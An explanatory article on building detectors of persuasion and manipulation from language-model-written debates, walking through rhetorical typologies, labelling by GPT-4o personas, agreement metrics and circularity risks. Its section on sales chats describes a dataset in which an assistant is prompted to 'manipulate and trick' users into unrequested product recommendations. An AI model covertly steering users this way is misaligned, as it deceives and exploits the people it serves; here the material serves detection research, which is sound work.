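# Training manipulation detectors on persuasion data written by language models

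## What is a manipulation detector, and why train one on machine-written text?

A manipulation detector is a program that scores a piece of text for some kind of persuasion. Some detectors give a single score for whether a message is manipulative at all. Others score each persuasive technique on a list, and a person then has to judge from those scores whether the message is manipulative.

Interest in such programs has grown because language models, the systems behind chatbots, have become good at changing people's minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 different models. Their attitudes moved by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody can read that many conversations by hand, so anyone studying what kind of persuasion they contain needs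 a program to sort them first.

One working detector is open to the public. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier* accepts a document, ignores everything after roughly the first 256 words, and returns any of 23 techniques (loaded language, appeal to fear, whataboutism and so on), each with a probability. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, work with a much shorter list of four:

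- **Causal:** the argument points to the good or bad consequences of an action.
- **Empirical:** it relies on evidence such as statistics, examples, anecdotes or citations.
- **Emotional:** it uses impassioned or provocative language to express or evoke feelings.
- **Moral:** it relies on ideas of right and wrong, justice, duty or the greater good.

Their detector gives an argument a score from 0 to 1 for each strategy, where 0 means definitely absent, 0.5 uncertain and 1 definitely present. In one of their machine-written debates, a line about organic food has the reader "imagine the fear and desperation of a mother" who cannot feed her children because food costs too much. A plausible output, with illustrative numbers, would be emotional 0.9, causal 0.5, moral 0.2 and empirical 0.1. The 0.9 means an emotional appeal is almost certainly present. It doesn't measure whether organic food really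 is too expensive or whether the line would change anyone's mind.

### Persuasion, rhetoric and manipulation

Persuasion, in the wide sense, is any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) both use the word this way. Some writers, including Simon, reserve it for honest influence, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. A rhetorical strategy is the kind of appeal an argument makes, and both honest and dishonest arguments have one.

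Emotional language and manipulation can occur separately, as two invented messages show. The first reads, "My brother died at nineteen because he wasn't wearing a seat belt. I think about it every day. Please wear yours." Suppose that every word is true. The message is highly emotional, but the grief is directly relevant to the decision, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotion into account. The second reads, "A trial of 4,000 adults found that this supplement cut heart attacks by 38 per cent." Suppose that no such trial took place. The tone is factual, but the message is a lie, so it counts as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition and under Jones and Bergen's.

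A detector for emotional appeals would flag the grieving sibling but not the fraud. A detector for empirical appeals would score the fraud as high as an honest report of a real trial, because nothing in the wording distinguishes them. Ji and colleagues make the same point when they call rhetorical strategies "orthogonal to veracity". In their data, a language model instructed to argue empirically wrote, without giving a source, that temporary curfews during the 2011 London riots cut crime by 70% in the affected areas. The argument is a good example of empirical rhetoric whether or not the figure is real.

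Scholars also disagree about where manipulation begins, and the selective use of true facts is a standard hard case. But rhetoric and honesty differ under any of their definitions.

### How a text classifier learns

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign labels. First, a person or another language model labels a collection of texts, giving each a score such as 0.9 for "emotional". Training then usually starts from a model that has already learned English reasonably well from a large amount of ordinary text. Ji and colleagues chose RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Fine-tuning adapts such a model to the new task. The training program feeds in a labelled argument and compares the model's output with the label. If the output is 0.6 and the label is 0.9, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the same input would give an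 output closer to 0.9. It repeats this over thousands of arguments.

A model can also memorise its examples, so a good score on the training data proves very little. Researchers therefore set some data aside. Ji and colleagues use an 8/1/1 split, so out of every 1,000 arguments, 800 go into training, 100 into a validation set for choosing settings, and 100 into a test set used only at the end. This guards against memorisation, but not against flaws that the training and test sets share. If the same author wrote all 1,000 arguments and the same labeller scored them, the author's habits and the labeller's mistakes will appear in both sets, and a detector that has learned them will get a higher test score as a result.

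Some detectors take fewer resources to build. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and fits a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to the internal numbers that the language model computes while processing a conversation. About 100 examples per category, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, were enough. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 dimensions of rhetoric with word lists and fixed rules, so a user can trace every score to particular features of the text. Even so, a language model proposed many of the entries in the word lists.

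### Three measures of agreement

**Spearman's ρ** compares two rankings. Suppose that people and a detector both score five texts for emotional appeal:

| Text | Human score | Human rank | Detector score | Detector rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |
| E | 0.10 | 5 | 0.35 | 5 |

The rankings differ only in the order of B and C. With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each text and n is the number of texts. Here Σd² = 2 and n = 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Because ρ depends only on order, halving every detector score would leave it at 0.9, so a high ρ doesn't help in deciding what score should raise an alarm.

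**Cohen's κ** measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance. Suppose two people each sort 100 texts into manipulative and not manipulative. They agree that 20 are manipulative and that 60 are not, so their agreement is 80%. Each person labelled 30 texts manipulative in total. Two people who applied that label at random 30% of the time would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of texts, so κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each person labelled only 10% of texts manipulative, chance alone would give 82% agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues report a κ of 0.33 between GPT-4 and a human annotator who labelled the strategies in charity appeals.

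**The F1 score** measures performance on yes-or-no detection. Suppose 10 texts in 100 are manipulative and the detector flags 12, 6 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are manipulative, is 6/12 = 0.5. Recall, the share of manipulative texts that are flagged, is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55. For several categories, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores.

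F1 can make a poor classifier look good. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which arguments in one dataset had shifted their readers' attitudes. Its F1 of 0.490 was the best of the four systems they compared on that dataset, but its accuracy of 0.328 was the worst. GPT-4o had answered yes to nearly everything, which gave it a recall of 0.984 and a precision of 0.326. These figures imply that about a third of the arguments were persuasive, so a program that always answered yes would also have reached an F1 of about 0.49.

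### Why researchers let a machine write the examples

Good human labels take a lot of work. For *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), each language had at least two annotators, a curator to correct their labels and a coordinator. All were native speakers who had done such work before, and they had detailed guidelines, live training sessions and regular meetings. The corpus has 222 documents with 7,412 labelled passages, spread very unevenly over 25 techniques. There are 1,110 cases of loaded language but only 74 of false equivalence. When speakers seldom use a technique, human labelling may yield only a few dozen examples of it, too few for a classifier to learn much from.

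The labels are also unreliable. To spot a straw man, an annotator has to remember what the other side actually said, perhaps several pages back. People disagree even on small judgements. When Gong and colleagues had three trained annotators decide whether single words and phrases belonged in a rhetorical category, all three agreed on only 67% of 218 items.

Existing datasets are hard to pool because their categories don't match. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) sorts a corpus of charity appeals into 41 strategies under 11 headings. The corpus's creators had used 10 labels, and another team had used 8 for online requests. Even the same label can mean different things. For example, Ji and colleagues point out that "logos", Aristotle's term for the appeal to reason, means evidence in some studies and logical inference in others.

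A classifier can also confuse topic with rhetoric, which is probably the most serious of these problems because test scores may not reveal it. In the Slavic corpus, appeals to values are more common in documents about abortion and demographics. A classifier trained on such data could score well by treating the word "abortion" as a sign of a values appeal, without learning anything about how such appeals work.

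*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) found strong signs of this in a neighbouring task, telling sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't. The team took 17 English datasets, trained classifiers on each one and tested them on all the others. The best classifiers averaged a macro F1 of 0.79 when the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When tested on a different dataset, 62% of the results fell below 0.65, on balanced data where random guessing would score about 0.5. The team then deleted punctuation and the words that give an argument its structure, such as "because", "should" and "against". One sentence about public transport shrank to "increase routes people transport easily". Across all the tests, the average scores of three standard models fell by at most 0.02, so these models had mostly not been using the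 structure of an argument. Some of the drop between datasets occurs because the 17 datasets define "argument" differently and a classifier can't satisfy conflicting labels, but the classifiers had also clearly relied on subject matter.

A generator, meaning a language model that writes examples to order, can get around these problems. It can produce thousands of false equivalences and, more usefully, examples of every strategy on every topic. Ji and colleagues had models debate 146 controversial topics under instructions to use a given strategy or to avoid it. In the organic food debate, the line about the desperate mother comes from an argument against organic farming, which says that low yields make food too expensive. Under instructions to avoid emotion, the model made the same case in terms of "food shortages and higher prices". The two arguments have nearly the same topic, side and reasoning,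 and differ mainly in the emotional appeal. With enough such pairs, the words "organic" and "farming" no longer predict the label, so the detector has to learn other features that do.

Machine-written text is also ethically convenient. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which also included experiments on people, used simulated participants to collect far more dialogues than human studies would allow. The researchers could also give the model under test more adversarial instructions in those dialogues, because no real person was on the receiving end.

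The "something else" that training finds, though, may be the generator's own style rather than rhetoric. Ji and colleagues print two samples of arguments written to be emotional, one on organic food and one on hunting. Both invite the reader to "imagine" a scene and contain the word "heart-wrenching". Two samples prove little, but a detector could do very well on a test set full of such writing by learning a handful of stock phrases, and then miss an angry voter who uses none of them. The labels are also a concern, because they came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and may not capture how newer models persuade. So the question is whether a detector trained on machine-written debates recognises persuasion by people, or by models stronger than GPT-4o.

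## How is a detector built from simulated debates?

Ji and colleagues got nearly all of their training text and labels from language models. People wrote the prompts and chose the topics, along with eight short example arguments to guide the labeller. Models then wrote, checked, edited and scored the debates. Each of these steps affected which patterns ended up in the data.

### Topics and strategies

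Ji and colleagues began with 475 keywords from Opposing Viewpoints, a database of material on American social controversies from the publisher Gale. Two annotators judged whether public discussion of each keyword in the United States shows at least two distinct and opposing viewpoints, and both said yes for 146 keywords. GPT-4o then expanded each of those into a pair of stances for the debaters to defend, such as "We should legalize marijuana" and "We should not legalize marijuana".

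This selection suits research on American politics, and annotators classed 121 of the 146 topics as political. But much persuasion, such as a scammer asking for a password or a friend asking for a loan, involves no public controversy.

The four strategies combine two older ideas. Aristotle distinguished appeals to reason, to emotion and to the speaker's credibility. Modern psychologists distinguish cognitive persuasion, which uses reasoning and evidence, from affective persuasion, which stirs emotional and moral reactions. Ji and colleagues class causal arguments (about consequences) and empirical arguments (about evidence) as cognitive, and emotional and moral arguments as affective.

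Two of the typology's rules for borderline cases matter in practice. An argument that predicts observable consequences is causal "with or without evidence". So "a higher minimum wage will close small shops" is causal even though it cites no evidence, and adding a survey of shopkeepers would make it empirical as well. Feelings that carry a moral judgement, such as compassion or a sense of betrayal, count as moral rather than emotional. Users of the detector need to know this rule because many readers would call a plea for compassion emotional. The typology has no separate category for the speaker's credibility, flattery or time pressure.

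### A debate under instructions

Each agent is a language model with its own standing instructions. Two agents debate each topic eight times, because there are four strategies and the instruction can be to use or avoid each one. The prompt places the agent in an online political debate, gives it a stance and a definition of the strategy, and tells it to hold its position and behave like a real human. Each argument can be up to 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 English words. In the "avoid" debates, the prompt forbids the strategy "in any explicit or implicit form".

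One pair of arguments defends using alternative medicine alongside conventional treatment. When told to argue empirically, the model wrote that "research has shown" that acupuncture and herbal medicine can complement ordinary care, but it didn't name any of the research. When told to avoid empirical argument, it used a metaphor instead of evidence, comparing the combination to "adding different colors to a painting".

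Other pairs differ in substance as well as in causal argument. In a debate on capitalism, the causal version explains how competition pushes companies to innovate and improve their social impact. The version without causal argument mostly observes that capitalism is widespread and that many people like it, because there is little to argue about in a policy debate without mentioning consequences. A detector trained on pairs like this might partly learn to tell substantial arguments from thin ones.

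After each turn, a model judges whether the argument uses the strategy, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the answer conflicts with the instruction, a model is prompted to revise the argument, up to twice. The revision may be an entirely new argument as long as it stays on the same side. This process pushes every argument towards a version in which the strategy is clearly present or clearly absent to a language model, so the data probably has too few of the half-moral, half-practical remarks that people often make.

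The judge checks each argument's strategy but not which side it supports. One agent had the stance "We should not allow hunting altogether", but its emotional argument made the usual case for hunting by describing a starving deer in winter, "its ribs showing through its thinning coat", and diseases that could wipe out whole herds. This error hardly affects the detector, because the passage is emotional whichever side it supports, but it would mislead anyone who used the data to study stances.

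Next, an editing prompt removes polite phrases such as "I understand" and "I appreciate". At the end of each round, other prompts check whether the debate has gone off topic, whether the round repeats the previous one, and whether the two sides now agree. The agents redo any round that goes off topic or repeats the previous one. The debate ends when the two sides agree, or after five rounds if they don't.

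Eight debates on each of 146 topics make 1,168 in total. With two arguments per round, five rounds in every debate would give 11,680 arguments. The actual total is 11,420, averaging 63.4 words each. The missing 260 arguments equal 130 rounds, so if early agreement explains the whole shortfall, at most 130 debates, about one in nine, ended before the fifth round. The prompt told the agents not to be easily persuaded, and they rarely were, so the data consists mostly of attempts to persuade an opponent who keeps disagreeing. It contains little persuasion that begins by agreeing with someone, because the prompts discourage agreement and the editing removes many of the phrases that usually express it.

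The debaters also have no age, job or history, only a stance. *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information* (2025) suggests that this makes their arguments somewhat less varied. In its experiments with simulated speakers from eight countries, repeated reminders of each speaker's profile and culture made the arguments more diverse and informative and the stances more consistent.

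### Where the debate generator came from

Much of this method comes from an earlier generator, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *Communication is All You Need* as a general source of persuasive dialogue. Several of the same researchers later worked on the detector. The topics came from NormBank, a collection of social norms. For example, one agent might have to persuade another to pick flowers in a cemetery. Of the 200 dialogues they produced for testing, 98 concerned taboos, which the team favoured because language models often refuse to argue for them.

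Ma and colleagues found that the dialogues were too short when GPT-3.5 played every role. GPT-4o wrote fluently but kept drifting off topic, and Claude 3 refused to argue for taboo behaviour. GPT-4 gave the best results, but to save money they used it only to monitor quality and logic, and used GPT-3.5 for the speaking and editing. Ji and colleagues say that GPT-4o wrote the stances and labels, but describe the debates only as "GPT-generated".

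Stripping out polite phrases also comes from the earlier system. Ma and colleagues found that softeners such as "I understand your concerns" accumulated from round to round, until some dialogues contained little else. For their labels, Ma and colleagues had an annotation agent estimate how far each speaker's view had shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Ji and colleagues wanted to know which strategies an argument used.

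The earlier system controlled strategy with an optional line in the prompt, "Use only [logical/emotional] strategies". Ji and colleagues built their whole dataset around this control, and an experiment by Ma and colleagues shows why that was sensible. Ma's team let the generator choose its own strategies in 25 dialogues on five topics, and human annotators marked which ones it used. Logical appeals and talk of outcomes were the most common overall. Emotional appeals were more frequent in personal topics such as starting a family, and moral appeals in policy topics such as vaccine mandates. So the choice of strategy can depend on the topic in machine-written text too, unless some prompts require each strategy and others forbid it on every topic.

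Ma and colleagues also tested how natural the text was. They paired 400 machine-written utterances with human rewrites and asked three annotators to identify the machine's version in each pair. The annotators were right 51% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the rewriters were told to keep the original meaning, so both versions made the same argument in much the same way. The test therefore gives some evidence about the wording, but very little about whether a person would have argued that way.

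In a second test, two annotators rated 50 whole dialogues on a three-point scale. The dialogues scored a perfect 3 for clarity, but 2.56 for sounding human and only 2.34 for introducing new information. The annotators complained of repeated points, stiff language and later rounds that added little. Ji and colleagues check for repetition but compare each round only with the one before it, so they can miss an argument from round one that returns in round four.

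### From ratings to labels

Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o score every argument for all four strategies instead of using the instruction as the label, with 1 for "use" and 0 for "avoid". They did this because an argument written to be emotional may also predict consequences or cite a figure, which the instruction wouldn't show. The scores still match the instructions closely, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.86.

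Five copies of GPT-4o rate each argument, each in the role of a different American with a given sex, age, race, education and party leaning. The team drew these personas from population statistics, so that education and party leaning vary with the other traits roughly as they do among real adults. The personas were meant to reproduce some of the variety among human annotators. Five profiles can't represent a country the way a survey sample can, and the printed list of age groups omits ages 50 to 59, though that may be an error in the table. More importantly, all five raters are the same model with the same definitions and examples, so averaging their ratings reduces random differences but can't correct a mistake that GPT-4o makes in every role.

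The labelling prompt contains two examples of each strategy, all from existing collections of human writing. Ji and colleagues used only examples that three human annotators had independently labelled the same way. One causal example reads, "Allowing prisoners to choose death reduces public pressure to improve the prison system." An emotional one is an angry complaint about the "disgusting weekly salaries" of footballers while health workers risk their lives. Such clear cases illustrate the categories but give the labeller less guidance on borderline cases.

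Each rating runs from 1 (definitely not using the strategy) through 3 (uncertain) to 5 (definitely using it). A mild but unmistakable moral remark can therefore earn a 5. To get the label, Ji and colleagues take the average x of the five ratings and compute (x − 1)/4, which turns the range from 1 to 5 into a range from 0 to 1. Three invented arguments show the result:

| Invented ratings for "emotional" | Average x | Label (x − 1)/4 |
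|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

The last two arguments get the same label, even though every rater was unsure about one and the raters disagreed sharply about the other. The detector trains only on the average rating, so it can't learn to tell an ambiguous argument from a divisive one.

### Training a small model to give the same scores

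Because the labels are numbers, Ji and colleagues treat the task as a regression, where the model predicts a number instead of choosing a category. This keeps information that a yes-or-no cutoff would lose, since a cutoff at 0.5 would treat labels of 0.55 and 1.0 alike. Regression models are usually trained to reduce the squared error. If the label is 0.9, a prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 and a prediction of 0.85 has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, so large errors affect training more than small ones. The researchers train a separate model for each strategy.

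The team compared two starting points, RoBERTa-base and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The Llama model is roughly 25 times as large, so the team trained it with QLoRA, a method that uses less memory. QLoRA stores the original parameters in a compressed 4-bit form, leaves them unchanged, and trains only a small correction. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted one multiplies by W + (α/r)BA, in which B and A are thin matrices with an inner dimension of r. Ji and colleagues set r to 256 and α to 512, so the standard formula multiplies BA by 2.

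RoBERTa matched GPT-4o's scores better overall, and the team chose it for the final detector, which they trained on debates from all 146 topics. Llama's larger size evidently helped little on a narrow task with short texts.

The main reason to train a detector, rather than have GPT-4o rate every new argument, is cost. Labelling the synthetic debates took 57,100 sets of ratings, five for each argument. Ji and colleagues then used the detector to score 3,307 arguments from US presidential debates and nearly 43,000 from five other collections. Rating these with GPT-4o in the same way would have taken more than 230,000 further sets, and the researchers had already left its ratings out of one check on presidential debates for lack of budget. A small model also runs on the user's own hardware, so private messages needn't go to an outside company, and its scores don't change when a provider updates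 or withdraws a model. However, the detector only predicts the average rating that GPT-4o's five personas would have given, including any errors they would have made.

### Hidden motives and hidden sales pitches

Ji and colleagues' debaters each defend a public stance, so they don't need to find out anything about each other. In ordinary life, a persuader often has to guess what the other person believes and wants. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a generator around that guesswork in *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind*. They object to datasets in which one model writes both speakers, because information leaks between the roles. In one of their examples, a traveller who likes popular attractions suddenly complains about crowds, which fits the persuader's assigned plan of avoiding tourist areas.

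In their system, GPT-4o first writes a set of beliefs and desires for the person being persuaded. Only the agent playing that person sees them, so the persuader has to infer them from the replies. The design assumes that people act when they have both a relevant belief and a desire. For example, someone goes to the post office if they believe it's open and want to send a letter. To get them to go, a persuader has to make sure they have both, but removing either one will stop them.

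The persuader still gets help from an observer agent that has access to the hidden beliefs and desires. The observer compares them with the persuader's guess and sends a correction when the guess is wrong. The persuader then writes a new dialogue. Human persuaders get no such help, so the finished dialogues probably contain fewer misjudgements than real ones.

The resulting dataset, CToMPersu, has 6,275 dialogues in 35 domains, including travel, health and business. GPT-3.5 judged 95.6% of the sampled dialogues free of leaks, compared with 78.6% for DailyPersuasion, an earlier dataset written by GPT-4, and 97.8% for a collection of charity appeals between real people. Those people couldn't read each other's instructions, so the 2.2% of human dialogues that failed are probably the judge's errors, and CToMPersu's score is close to the highest this judge could give. Unlike the simulated debates,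 its dialogues contain arguments fitted to one person's reasons. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to make language models more persuasive, not to detect persuasion, so a team building a detector would still have to label the strategies.

Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, generated 630 chats specifically for detection. Each is between a virtual assistant and a user from one of five age groups, the youngest being children aged three to ten. A classifier has to decide whether the user asked for a product recommendation, the assistant recommended one unprompted, or no product came up. The answer depends on the order of events. "This weighted blanket might help" is a fair reply to someone shopping for blankets, but in one sample chat the user has only mentioned sore legs after a long walk, and the assistant steers the conversation to a blanket. Ji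 and colleagues' detector trains on individual arguments, so it can't learn a pattern that spans several turns.

Deol and colleagues capture the order of the messages by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adding a marker for the speaker, and passing the sequence through a small neural network that reads it forwards and backwards. The network classified 78.6% of the chats correctly. GPT-4 reached 86.4% with one example of each class in its prompt, and 65.4% without examples. The system takes up about 400 megabytes and could run on the user's own device, so nobody else would need to read the chats.

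Labeling the chats took little work because each chat's prompt specified its class. Two annotators read the chats and corrected or regenerated those that didn't fit, and they found only ten borderline cases. This method works because it is much easier to verify whether a user asked for a recommendation than whether an argument is moral.

The way the chats are written is more of a problem, because one model produces both sides of each chat in a single pass, an arrangement that Zhang and colleagues criticise. According to the prompt for 100 of the chats with unsolicited recommendations, the assistant will "manipulate and trick" the user, and the user must not ask for tips or suggestions. The model therefore writes the user's lines with the sales pitch already specified in its prompt. In the sample chat, the user says that the blanket "does sound appealing" and thanks the assistant for the tip,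 whereas a real customer might have changed the subject or got annoyed.

For 330 of the chats, the researchers drew on eleven tactics from research on salespeople, including ingratiation, exchange and pressure. These have no clear place in Ji and colleagues' typology, so the data includes some tactics that the debates miss, although the classifiers don't identify which tactic is used. In this part of the dataset, the model made the chats without a sale by rewriting chats that had one to remove the promotion. This produced closely matched pairs, much like the "use" and "avoid" debates.

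The other 100 chats without a sale came from a separate prompt, whose example is small talk about the weather, so a classifier might learn to associate some subjects with honest assistants. The prompts for sales chats include an instruction to put double angle brackets around the product's first mention, and those brackets still appear in the chat that Deol and colleagues gave GPT-4 as an example. If the brackets also remained in the training and test chats, a classifier could use them to recognise a sales chat even more easily than by its subject.

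## Where does the method check a model against itself?

A classifier that recognised sales chats by their leftover brackets would still pass a test made of chats from the same prompts. The simulated debates probably contain no flaw that obvious, but a milder version of the problem, called circularity, can arise whenever the data, the labels and the standard for judging the detector all come from one model or a few closely related ones. A circular test can still give the right answer, but nobody can tell from a high score alone whether the detector is recognising real rhetoric or habits that the models share.

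### Following one argument through the pipeline

If GPT models treat "heart-wrenching" as the mark of an emotional argument, the generator will use the word in the starving deer example from the hunting debate, the judge (probably another GPT model) will approve the passage, GPT-4o will give it a high score, and the detector will learn to do the same. Ji and colleagues tested the detector mostly by comparing its output with GPT-4o's scores for other passages made in the same way, so the test will count the detector's answer as correct.

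Human raters only partly break this loop. Ji and colleagues recruited 355 college-educated people to give their own ratings of a sample of the debates, on the same scale as GPT-4o. Before rating, they studied two examples of each strategy and took a quiz, and anyone who failed it twice had to leave. The examples and quiz questions came from the same pool as the eight examples in GPT-4o's prompt. Teaching people and GPT-4o the same scheme is sensible, since otherwise they might disagree only about what "moral" means. But their agreement then shows that they apply a taught scheme in similar ways, and is weaker evidence that untrained readers would sort the arguments like this.

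A corpus of online petitions labelled for moral emotions is both one source of the pool and an external test of the moral detector. The overlap is probably harmless, because RoBERTa never trained on the eight examples, and they are too few to account for a result on a whole corpus. Still, the corpus isn't entirely independent of the categories, since it helped to illustrate them.

### High scores against GPT-4o, lower scores against people

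Ji and colleagues report four sets of Spearman correlations on the synthetic debates. The detector here is the final model, tested on arguments left out of its training.

| Strategy | Instruction and GPT-4o label | Detector and GPT-4o label | Detector and people | GPT-4o label and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| Empirical | 0.805 | 0.921 | 0.637 | 0.622 |
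| Emotional | 0.785 | 0.890 | 0.644 | 0.599 |
| Moral | 0.863 | 0.950 | 0.729 | 0.716 |

The correlations are between 0.79 and 0.95 when GPT-4o supplies the scores, and between 0.60 and 0.73 when people do. Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits how well anything can match them, so GPT-4o's mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

The team ran a separate experiment to check whether the detector depended on topic. They trained RoBERTa on debates from 101 political topics and tested it on 20 other political topics and 25 non-political ones. Its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 to 0.94 on the new political topics and 0.85 to 0.92 on the non-political ones, only slightly below the 0.87 to 0.94 on familiar topics. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't rely on subject matter the way the argument classifiers studied by Feger and colleagues did.

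But the same model wrote the texts on the new topics, and a phrase it uses often, such as "heart-wrenching", can help a detector on any topic. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that texts by one model resemble each other more than they resemble another model's texts, even when their topics differ. The study measured this in Bemba and Aymara, languages in which the models write repetitively, and reports that the effect is minimal in languages such as English. Research on the related problem of detecting machine-written text shows, however, that English text does carry some signature. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested classifiers of machine-written text on the output of language models released after the training data was collected. The share of machine text that the classifiers missed varied greatly from one new model to the next,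 apparently because they had learned patterns specific to their datasets.

### What the detector inherits from its teacher

The detector matches people about as well as GPT-4o does. For causal arguments the correlations are 0.607 and 0.612. If the detector has simply copied GPT-4o's judgement, the two should also differ from people on the same arguments. A partial correlation gives a rough check, because it measures how closely the detector and GPT-4o agree once what each shares with the human ratings has been removed. Writing D for the detector, G for GPT-4o and H for people, the formula is

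(r_DG − r_DH × r_GH) / √((1 − r_DH²)(1 − r_GH²)).

For moral arguments, the partial correlation between the detector's scores and GPT-4o's, controlling for human ratings, is (0.950 − 0.729 × 0.716) / √((1 − 0.729²)(1 − 0.716²)) ≈ 0.90. For the other strategies it is between 0.82 and 0.87. So when GPT-4o rates an argument as more moral than people do, the detector usually does too. The calculation assumes that all three correlations cover much the same arguments. It also probably overstates how much error the detector inherits from GPT-4o, since an average of a few human ratings is noisy and both models may have detected some real rhetoric that the human ratings missed.

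On three of the four strategies, the detector agrees with people slightly more than GPT-4o does, most clearly on emotion. This is probably because training on thousands of arguments averages out GPT-4o's random errors, though not its consistent ones.

Labels inherited from a language model may also make a detector overconfident. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on language-model labels. With human labels, 2–14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.9. The share was 11–30% with labels from a GPT model and 21–39% with labels from Qwen. The GPT-trained classifiers had the same balance of false alarms and misses as those trained on human labels, so comparing error types alone would not have revealed the difference. Moderators often review only the cases where a classifier is unsure, so they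 would see fewer of these high-confidence errors.

### Why clear-cut examples raise the scores

The instructions to use or avoid a strategy produce many arguments at the extremes, and extremes are easy to rank. Here are eight invented texts, ranked by two raters from most to least emotional:

| Text | Type | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Told to use emotion | 1 | 2 |
| B | Told to use emotion | 2 | 1 |
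| C | Mixed | 3 | 5 |
| D | Mixed | 4 | 3 |
| E | Mixed | 5 | 6 |
| F | Mixed | 6 | 4 |
| G | Told to avoid emotion | 7 | 8 |
| H | Told to avoid emotion | 8 | 7 |

The raters agree on which texts are emotional and which aren't, but not on any finer ranking. For the four mixed texts alone, Σd² = 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Adding the four easy texts brings Σd² to 14 and ρ to 1 − 84/504 ≈ 0.83, which would count as strong agreement in most papers.

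Something similar happened in research on search engines. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a comparison of 75 search systems in which a language model and human assessors had each judged the results. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was 0.89 for all 75 systems but only 0.51 for the best 20, where the differences were small. Including very poor systems had raised the overall correlation and hidden the weaker agreement about the best ones.

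In the debate data, the effect is greatest for the correlation (ρ) between the instruction and GPT-4o's label, because this correlation covers only arguments whose prompt mentioned the strategy in question. Since the instruction is yes-or-no, ρ can't reach 1 unless many scores are tied. With equal numbers of "use" and "avoid" arguments and no ties, the maximum is √3/2, about 0.87. Ties in GPT-4o's scores raise this limit, but a ρ of 0.863 for moral arguments still means that nearly all the "use" arguments scored above the "avoid" ones. One would expect this after a judge has sent back arguments that didn't follow the instruction.

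The detector's own correlations are less exposed to this problem. For any one strategy, only about a quarter of the arguments came from a prompt to use or avoid it, and the rest came from debates about the other three strategies. Those other arguments may still score near the extremes, since an argument written to be empirical may contain no emotion at all. A fairer test would report the correlation separately for arguments that GPT-4o scored between, say, 0.3 and 0.7, because someone monitoring real messages will meet many such cases.

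Ji and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. The human raters also gave clearly higher scores to arguments written to use a strategy than to those written to avoid it, and the difference was highly significant for all four strategies. So people can recognize the contrast too, not only GPT models. However, this supports the generator more than the detector, because a detector can separate the two groups well on average and still rank texts poorly within each group, as the eight invented texts show.

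### Do related models favour each other?

Circularity has been studied more outside persuasion, and search engines offer an extreme case. Clarke and Dietz simulated a competition in which every search system reordered its results using a language model's relevance judgements, and the organisers then scored the systems with the same judgements. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with human judgements. The reordering had improved the human-judged scores too, so the model's judgements had some value, but the circular score greatly exaggerated it. Ji and colleagues' test is less circular, because their detector has to predict GPT-4o's scores for new arguments and can't look them up.

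In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to a teacher and its student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained small student models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. If a student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its win rate with GPT-4o is 20% above the average of 50%. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students in a pair.

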